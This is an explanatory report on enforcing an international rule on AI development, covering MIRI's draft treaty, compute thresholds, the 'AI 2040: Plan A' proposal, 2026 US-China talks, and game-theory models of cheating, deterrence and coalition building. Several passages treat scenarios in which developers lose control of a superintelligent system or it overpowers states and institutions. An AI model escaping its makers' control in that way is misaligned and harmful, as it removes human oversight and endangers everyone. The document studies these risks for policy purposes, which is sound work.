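# Enforcing a global rule on AI development when not everyone will comply

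## What would a global rule on AI development require, and does one exist?

A global rule on AI development is an agreement among states to limit how far, or how fast, anyone may advance the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from capping the size of individual projects to stopping all work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most supporters fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity could die out as a result. Others mainly want time to deal with lost jobs, cyberattacks and new weapons.

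The central problem is that a rule followed only by cautious developers delays AI development and then leaves their rivals in the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

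A global rule on AI development has to forbid something outsiders can recognise. It also needs verification, which is checking whether actors follow the rule, and enforcement, which is whatever states do to prevent, stop or punish a breach. The coalition is the group of states that accept the rule and try to uphold it.

### What the rule would restrict

Companies make an AI model by training it. Computers work through an enormous body of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters, until its predictions improve. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both activities consume processing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and they give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. For a language model the usual estimate is:

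training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting any later training by trial and error.

A rule could target this compute, the research behind the models, or what the models can do. A model's abilities are what make it dangerous, but nobody can test them before the model exists, and experts disagree about which tests matter. A developer does know the rough size of a training run before it starts. Large runs also need AI chips, the specialised processors that companies buy in large numbers to train and run advanced AI. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the facts that these chips are expensive, that frontier development takes thousands of them, and that few firms can make them. For these reasons, most proposals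 include a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the rule bans a training run or requires monitoring.

A limit on training compute becomes less effective over time. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a training run of a fixed size produces a more capable model each year. The limit therefore slows progress but doesn't stop it. Stopping it would require restricting research too, which is much more intrusive because a good deal of research happens on whiteboards and small machines.

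Proposals for a global rule differ in what they restrict. A compute cap bans only training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. A halt is meant to stop AI from becoming any more capable, so it has to cover research as well as compute. Licensing requires developers to get a regulator's approval before they train or release a model, without setting a fixed ceiling.

Pacing means deliberately controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed, and it is better understood as a goal than as a single instrument. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four ways for a government to do it:

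- Companies stop improving their frontier models for a time, for instance by spending all their compute on inference.
- Companies spend a minimum share of compute on outside customers (perhaps 70%) and another on safety work (perhaps 25%), with nearly all the code and results of that safety work made public.
- Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
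- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The first item is a temporary halt, and the last is close to licensing. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the ideal but concede that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it or do it badly. They wrote the list for the United States and think most of it would also apply to an international agreement.

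### The MIRI agreement

The most fully drafted proposal for a halt, published with treaty text in November 2025, comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the coalition to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The 10-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall just below the ban and would need approval.

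That is a strict ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies could not legally repeat either training run, though people could keep using existing models. The argument for setting the ceiling below what companies have already built is that nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, and the consequences of setting it too high could be irreversible.

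A second limit bars anyone from gathering chips with more processing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 manage about 8 × 10^15. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster passes 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but needs four years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small cluster could therefore easily exceed the lower threshold undetected, but a banned run would be impractical without pooling several clusters or finding a better algorithm.

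The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them, at first with inspectors on site. It would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the rule harder to verify. Without this research ban, the rule would cap compute but not halt development. To deal with states that stay outside, the drafters expect to rely mainly on American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of dangerous projects.

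The arrangement might last for decades. The drafters admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. In late 2025, they judged it technically sufficient "if implemented today". By their reasoning about algorithms, the same thresholds permit more capable models each year, so a coalition that started later would probably need lower ones or a tighter research ban.

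### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published a rival design called *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a story, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan begins with a pause, in which each country publicly declares its AI computing facilities and the world stops all new training runs, probably with checks that chips are used only for inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, and if one government objects to what another's companies are doing, the two can negotiate a ban on it. The companies don't publish the models' parameters, because a covert project or a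 terrorist group could use them immediately.

The two governments also ensure that neither gains by leaving the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapses, each country will move to seize the other's centres, and each will destroy its own chips before that happens. The paper calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

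Plan A would therefore control the pace of AI development, while the MIRI agreement would halt it. The agreement would also restrict compute. Plan A would let the stock of chips grow under inspection while governments hold back algorithmic progress, partly so that open projects stay well ahead of hidden ones.

The disagreement is about how long a treaty can last. Plan A predicts that a full stop would collapse within a decade or so, perhaps at a worse moment than the present, and argues that a covert project is more likely to succeed the longer everyone else is stopped. It proposes using the time the treaty lasts to learn to control gradually stronger systems. Someone who expects the treaty to hold, or who thinks we would learn little about safety from stronger systems, should prefer the halt. Plan A acknowledges this and describes a halt, which it calls "Plan S", as a serious option that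 might even be better.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised another problem, arguing that if researchers may still share their ideas, somebody will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would not prevent this. The reader wanted security clearances and secrecy for AI research, with Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The reply was that secrecy would not solve the problem, because both governments would then know the algorithm and either could run it without the other finding out. Neither side had a good answer to such a discovery. It would also damage the MIRI agreement, although that agreement's research ban is meant to make it less likely.

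### Who might break the rule

A holdout is a state that never accepts the rule. A cheater is a state or company that is bound by the rule and secretly breaks it. Either becomes a defector once it does what the rule forbids. The difference matters because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A holdout that trains a giant model has broken no promise and may do so openly, so the coalition has to find enough leverage over it. The coalition has a legal complaint against a cheater, but has to discover the violation in time. A state can also weaken the rule without defecting by free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or enforcement while leaving the burden to them.

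States sign treaties, but private firms carry out most of the training runs that a rule would forbid, so each government must turn the treaty into domestic law and enforce it on its own industry. A firm that cheats against its government's wishes faces investigators at home as well as abroad, but if its government is helping, the violation is in effect a state project and domestic investigators will not expose it. Firms can also rent computing power in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese entities doing this. A rule has to settle which government is responsible for training runs on computing power rented abroad.

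### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty limits AI research, the size of training runs, or the abilities of the resulting models. So far in 2026, people in the industry have made a series of appeals, and the United States and China have held some talks.

The appeals began in late July with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

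On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for progress to slow immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Critics saw self-interest in Amodei's proposals, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said they would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

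A company could carry out only one part of Amodei's plan on its own. Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops so that they could watch its safety practices from within, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The rest depends on governments. The Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) that American firms may need antitrust waivers before they can agree on standards, and that democratic governments would have to coordinate with authoritarian ones so that Chinese firms don't speed up while American firms slow down. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a law that could block unsafe models and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. It isn't clear that Beijing would join the slowdown under such a ban.

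Governments have promised less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue. At their Washington summit in September they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.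 Three days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to a secondary source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, which Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reproduces from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the quotations little support. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention guardrails. On the same day, Trump told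 the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most definite result was an agreement, reported afterwards by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to keep humans involved in any major military action. That would restrict how armies use AI but not what companies can build.

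None of these statements requires anyone to train a smaller model or delay building one. The companies can withdraw their pledges, and the two governments have committed only to talk and to keep humans in military decisions. American domestic policy is also voluntary. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, developers may submit new frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. KSL reported that bipartisan efforts in the Senate to write something stronger had stalled by late September. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

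## Why would a state or company break the rule?

A government that signs a rule on AI still has to decide whether to obey it. That decision depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, what it expects to gain by building it first, and whether it trusts its rivals to obey. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these beliefs interact.

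### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a treaty forbids two states from building superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post from August 2026, assigns a value to each outcome. If neither state builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one state builds it first and keeps control, that state gains W and the other loses W. If the first state to build it loses control, there is a catastrophe and each state loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

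Let W be 10 and D be 90. If the chance of losing control is 5%, a state that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The same arithmetic gives the rest of its payoffs:

| 5% chance of losing control | Rival obeys | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state obeys | 0 | −14 |
| This state builds | 5 | −4.5 |

This state does better by building whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both build and end up at −4.5, although both would have preferred 0.

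Now raise the chance of losing control to 20% and leave everything else alone:

| 20% chance of losing control | Rival obeys | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state obeys | 0 | −26 |
| This state builds | −10 | −18 |

In a stag hunt, a state benefits from building AI that the rule forbids only if its rival builds it too. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. If both states obey, neither has a reason to change course, and the same is true if both build. An essay in Fortune (2026) describes the competition between the United States and China as a stag hunt, and lists avoiding mistakes, such as escalating against an exaggerated threat, among the benefits of cooperation.

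One game turns into the other when the chance of losing control passes W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argued that an agreement cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good.

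One reader of the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A company's chief executive might give that more weight than a government would.

Ash also argued that a state can't retaliate once its rival succeeds, because building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. The post replies that the harm a state would suffer by losing, however great, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but it leaves out how confident a state must be that its rival will obey. With the numbers in the second table, a state should obey only if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing the race is five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 71%. It also rises as the chance of losing control falls. With the original payoffs and an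 11% chance of losing control, the threshold is 90%. A stag hunt that is close to being a prisoner's dilemma is therefore only slightly safer than one.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and a race will start if even one of them thinks the risk is low. If one believes the 5% table and the other believes the 20% table, the first will build whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will build too, because −18 is better than −26.

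The United States and China currently have little confidence in each other. According to the full headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

A rule that slows development without banning it creates a slightly different temptation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, assume that one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. A cautious country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against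 a cautious rival then pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16, so accelerating is worthwhile unless the harm from the shared danger exceeds 16. Governments could reduce the temptation without agreeing on the danger. They could share the benefits of AI, which raises B, or make secret acceleration so slow and awkward that it hardly improves the odds. If x were 0.45, a shared harm of just over 4 would remove the incentive.

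### Leaders and laggards

These models treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one state a lead. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a pause only delays the contest, which one state still eventually wins.

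They measure catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt about the technology, their formulas give these results when the two states are level:

- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

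A state with a comfortable lead is more willing to pause than the laggard, because it will probably win anyway. As the lead grows, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2, since cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. The result is that the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. This suggests that a coalition should watch the states just behind the frontier at least as closely as those on it.

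They also describe the temptation to sprint as greatest near parity. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers can then reach advanced AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. The formulas partly support the article, because a pause needs both states to accept it, and the state that is behind accepts most easily when the two are exactly level.

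All these thresholds rest on assumed numbers. The 15% risk is a judgement drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has measured how governments value a safe win. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but a government that funds a safety institute can still want to win.

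### More rivals, and knowing more about them

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

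A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the level of safety each one chooses is

safety = µ / (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also adds danger in cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when more teams compete, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety. Less enmity between teams makes everyone safer, and so does a larger µ, because skill then matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

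Knowledge makes things worse. For µ = 2 and full enmity, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team knows exactly how much safety it can maintain and still win. At full enmity, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when they are in a close race.

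There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. When enmity between teams is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

The model's finding that some information is harmful matters for a global rule, because the rule depends on inspection. The harmful information in the model is how close rivals are to success, whereas an inspector mainly needs to know whether they are obeying. The model's teams also have no treaty to protect and cannot stay out of the race. The model therefore gives no reason to avoid inspections while a rule holds, though it does give a reason to design them to reveal little beyond compliance, since states that knew each other's exact progress might race more recklessly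 if the rule collapsed.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that arms control around superintelligence would be very unstable because "breakout" is too easy. In his view, a state a few months ahead could gain a permanent advantage, and every government would know it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this but argue that racing is still foolish.

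One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from two premises granted to the advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to develop it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. In this argument, three dangers follow from these premises.

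If a state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and it would be hardest to control if its abilities grew suddenly, as a decisive advantage requires. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Racing therefore threatens each state's survival, so rival states should prefer mutual restraint.

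The danger of war is plausible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that American AI could provoke preventive action even if it never becomes capable of overturning the balance of power, because adversaries would act on their perception of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more specifically that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

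But Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a rival that thinks it can win, because such a rival has less reason to attack and more reason to race. If the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, China's government may well think it can win.

The danger to domestic institutions is real and should worry an American voter. But it is a weak deterrent, because it need not worry a government that already concentrates power or company leaders who expect to be in charge.

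Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification depends heavily on their choice of payoffs. They give each state 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining itself while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should obey the rule if it thinks its rival is even 11% likely to obey, so even poor inspections could be good enough. But they also assume that a state regards falling under a rival's total control as a worst case, and a payoff only 1 point below that of a mutual race doesn't reflect that. Changing the 0 to −50 raises the required confidence to 86%. They could reply that a mutual race is almost as bad as defeat, which would lower the figure again, but nobody knows which governments would see it that way.

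Katzke and Futerman give an example in which restraint fails. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as the disaster. A government concerned only with survival would build it. They answer that the United States would hold back if it believed China would too, and that the two countries can come to believe this about each other.

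In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in *Just Security*, an online forum on law and national security, Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. The first claim depends on the second because, in a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state only if it has good reason to expect restraint from its rival.

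An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other winning. It argues that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets the prize. This doesn't follow, because a state that shares a 50% risk of destruction still faces a 50% risk of destruction. Racing makes sense there only if the rival is going to race anyway, which is the bad outcome of a stag hunt. Two fearful states could get stuck in that outcome, but the article doesn't show that they must.

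The evidence supports the claim that two governments have little reason to cheat if both think the danger is high and each can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman go further and say that an agreement would need little enforcement, because fear of conflict might be enough to prevent cheating. That holds only while every capable government shares the fear, and a rule meant to last for decades has to survive changes of leader, when a new leader may not share it.

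### How large a penalty would deter a defector?

A government that doesn't fear superintelligence enough to comply may still fear the consequences of breaking the rule. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a pact between the United States and China doesn't require trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and proposes making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the rational choice.

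A short calculation makes this precise. Let G be the gain a defector expects from breaking the rule. The coalition detects the breach with probability q. If it does, it carries out the penalty with probability r. The defector therefore faces the penalty with probability qr. Suppose the penalty also takes away the gain and imposes a further loss, S. The average result of defecting is then

(1 − qr)G − qrS.

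A state or company can expect to lose by breaking the rule when (1 − qr)G is less than qrS, where G is the gain from breaking it, S is the penalty, and qr is the probability of losing the gain and being penalized. If G = 100, q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, then qr = 0.3. The defector keeps the gain 70% of the time, which is worth 70 on average, so 0.3 × S has to exceed 70, which means the penalty must be greater than about 233.

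A coalition that catches six breaches in ten and punishes half of those punishes only 30% of breaches, so it has to threaten a penalty more than three times what the defector hopes to gain. Sanctions of that size are hard to imagine when the prize is military dominance. Catching every breach would lower the necessary penalty to twice the gain, while punishing every detected breach would lower it to about 1.7 times the gain. Improving the weaker of the two therefore helps more, and in treaties between great powers the weaker one may often be the will to punish.

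A company is easier to deter if its own government wants the rule to hold, because that government can seize chips and jail executives without risking a war. With the same detection rate and a 95% chance of punishment, the penalty only has to exceed about 75. But fines may not be enough, since a company can't lose more than it owns, and its executives might risk all of it for a large enough gain. If the government is secretly helping the company, the calculation for a state applies instead.

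The formula assumes a defector weighs average gains against average losses. But a leader who expects to lose power or territory anyway might accept much worse odds. G is also the defector's own estimate, so it takes a larger deterrent to stop an overconfident government than a realistic one.

### A defector too strong to punish

The calculation also assumes that the coalition can still punish the defector after it breaks the rule. That's reasonable for most treaties, since a country that breaks a trade agreement, for example, doesn't become harder to penalise. But a country that completes a controllable superintelligence might have the world's strongest army and most capable cyber forces, and the coalition might not dare to impose the penalty.

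Late detection then does almost nothing to deter a breach. Suppose the coalition makes half of its detections only after the project has succeeded. The useful detection rate in the example falls from 60% to 30%, and the necessary penalty rises from 233 to about 567. If all of its detections come too late, no threatened penalty is large enough.

The penalty needed to deter a violation also depends on whether punishment can take away the gain. A coalition could confiscate a state's chips, but not its knowledge of how to build superintelligence. If the defector keeps its gain even when punished, the penalty in the original example has to exceed 333 instead of 233.

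Abraham and colleagues identify the same problem in repeated games. Rivals who deal with each other indefinitely can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can respond to a betrayal by refusing to cooperate in future. But in their model, the arrival of artificial general intelligence ends the game, so nobody can retaliate afterward. They find that cooperation can still last if the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and restraint brings better returns in the meantime. By the same formula, the threat of retaliation weakens as the breakthrough seems closer, which is when a coalition would most need it.

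This problem is more serious if power would shift suddenly. Katzke and Futerman observe that if AI's military benefits arrived gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. A successful defector would then gain less by cheating and remain vulnerable to sanctions. If the shift were sudden, the coalition would have to act before the defector finished its project.

A coalition can deter cheating with a smaller penalty if it can stop projects before completion, because the defector then never gets the benefit of completing them. If the coalition could detect and halt nine projects in ten, a defector with 100 to gain would need to lose only about 11 on each failed attempt for cheating not to be worthwhile. Wasted money and confiscated chips might account for much of that loss. A coalition that relies on punishment afterwards has to threaten a far larger loss, and by then the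 defector may be able to ignore the threat.

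## Why would the majority join the rule and pay to enforce it?

There is no world government to make states sign treaties. International courts can put pressure on a state that breaks a treaty, but *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) points out that no institution can force it to comply. Members can also leave by giving notice. A rule on AI would therefore hold only if enough states found it worthwhile to join and those that joined found it worthwhile to punish anyone who broke it.

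A state that punishes a defector by cutting off trade loses that trade too. Suppose ten members could stop a defector by giving up trade worth 30 in total, and that stopping it is worth 10 to each of them. If they split the loss evenly, each would give up 3 to gain 10. But a member that expects the other nine to act anyway can contribute nothing and still gain its 10. If enough members think this way, the defector carries on. A member that valued stopping the defector at more than 30 would have reason to bear the whole loss itself, and the rest would let it. If there were two such members, each might wait for the other.

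People often put off deciding on penalties. In the experiment behind *Learning from regulatory failure*, groups had to manage a shared pool of resources. While 96% of them agreed on a way to conserve it, only a third set up penalties, and more than half chose not to have them. The groups with penalties cooperated better, with a median score of about 398 against 358. Since the groups chose whether to have penalties, the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

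### Barrett's coalition model

Much of the theory of voluntary treaties comes from the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a treaty achieves little when many countries share the problem and nobody outside the treaty can enforce it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version simple enough to work by hand.

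In a simple example with ten identical states, each state that complies with a rule gives up 10 units of benefit and provides 3 units to every state, itself included. A state that complies alone gives up 10 and gets 3 back, so it loses 7. If all ten comply, each gives up 10 and receives 30, for a net gain of 20.

Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to comply. Outsiders never comply, because it is not in their interest.

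| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (complying would bring −1, so they don't) | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

Four members make a stable coalition. If one left, the other three would lose by complying and would stop, so the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of complying to the benefit, which here is 10/3. The four members and six outsiders together gain 80 out of a possible 200.

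If outsiders face a penalty of more than 7, the fifth state does better by joining. At exactly 7 it is indifferent, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent state joins. The sixth through tenth states face the same difference of 7 between staying out and joining, so a penalty of that size brings every state in.

Barrett's most discouraging result is that fewer states cooperate as cooperation becomes more valuable. If each state's compliance were worth 6 to each state instead of 3, full cooperation would bring a total gain of 500, but the stable coalition would fall to two states. If it were worth only 1.1, all ten would join, for a total gain of 10. When compliance is very beneficial, the other states know that a few will go ahead without them, so they can stay out and still benefit.

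More elaborate models still mostly predict a small coalition. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) surveys the field and traces the usual prediction, that two or three countries will join without extra incentives, to the early 1990s.

### When a threat to punish is credible

The most obvious penalty for leaving is for everyone else to give up the rule too. With ten members, this threat is not credible, because after one departure the other nine would still get 17 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Researchers call a treaty renegotiation-proof if its members would not prefer to forgive a breach once it had happened. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) says that players will not carry out a punishment that hurts them all.

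A milder threat has the same problem. Suppose that after a breach, the offender has to comply for one round while the others stop complying. Each punisher gets 3 in that round. Forgiving the offender would bring each of them only 2 in a four-state treaty, so they prefer to punish, but 20 in a ten-state treaty, so they forgive. In an AI halt, punishing this way would require members to resume the race they joined the treaty to avoid, which makes the threat even less believable.

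A threat is credible if the state making it would be at least as well off carrying it out as not. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a credible threat that worked. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect.

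The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had much weaker enforcement. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But each country also had to agree to its own next limit, so a country that had exceeded its limit could insist on a new one high enough to cancel the penalty.

Barrett adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. This is a problem for a rule on AI, because deterring a government that hopes for military dominance takes a very large penalty. Members could partly avoid this by handing over something valuable in advance. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a climate fund that refunds members as they cut emissions. An AI coalition could similarly hold deposits and keep those of members that cheat. The other members would be willing to impose that penalty,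 but no government is likely to deposit a sum comparable to what it hopes to gain from superintelligence.

In Barrett's models, a coalition that can stop members from leaving needs no extra measures to make them comply, since the worst a cheater can do is behave like an outsider. This holds only if everyone can see who is cheating. A government running a secret AI project would keep the benefits of membership while breaking the rule, and might do more harm than one that openly refused to join and was watched by its rivals.

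### Nordhaus's climate club

If members can't credibly threaten to abandon the rule, they can threaten outsiders with a penalty in another area, such as trade. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a group of countries that each keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. Members go on cutting emissions whatever outsiders do. A small tariff also tends to benefit the country that charges it, at the exporter's expense, so members can gain by punishing outsiders.

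Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. In one example the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding. Its gains and losses in billions of dollars a year are:

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one, partly because it avoids paying the tariff and partly because it can charge the tariff to others.

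Nordhaus then ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5% to get most of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff failed to bring in every region, and at medium tariffs the $100 club cut emissions less than the $50 club did because so few regions joined. This is because the cost of complying climbs steeply as the carbon price rises, while the harm a given tariff does stays the same.

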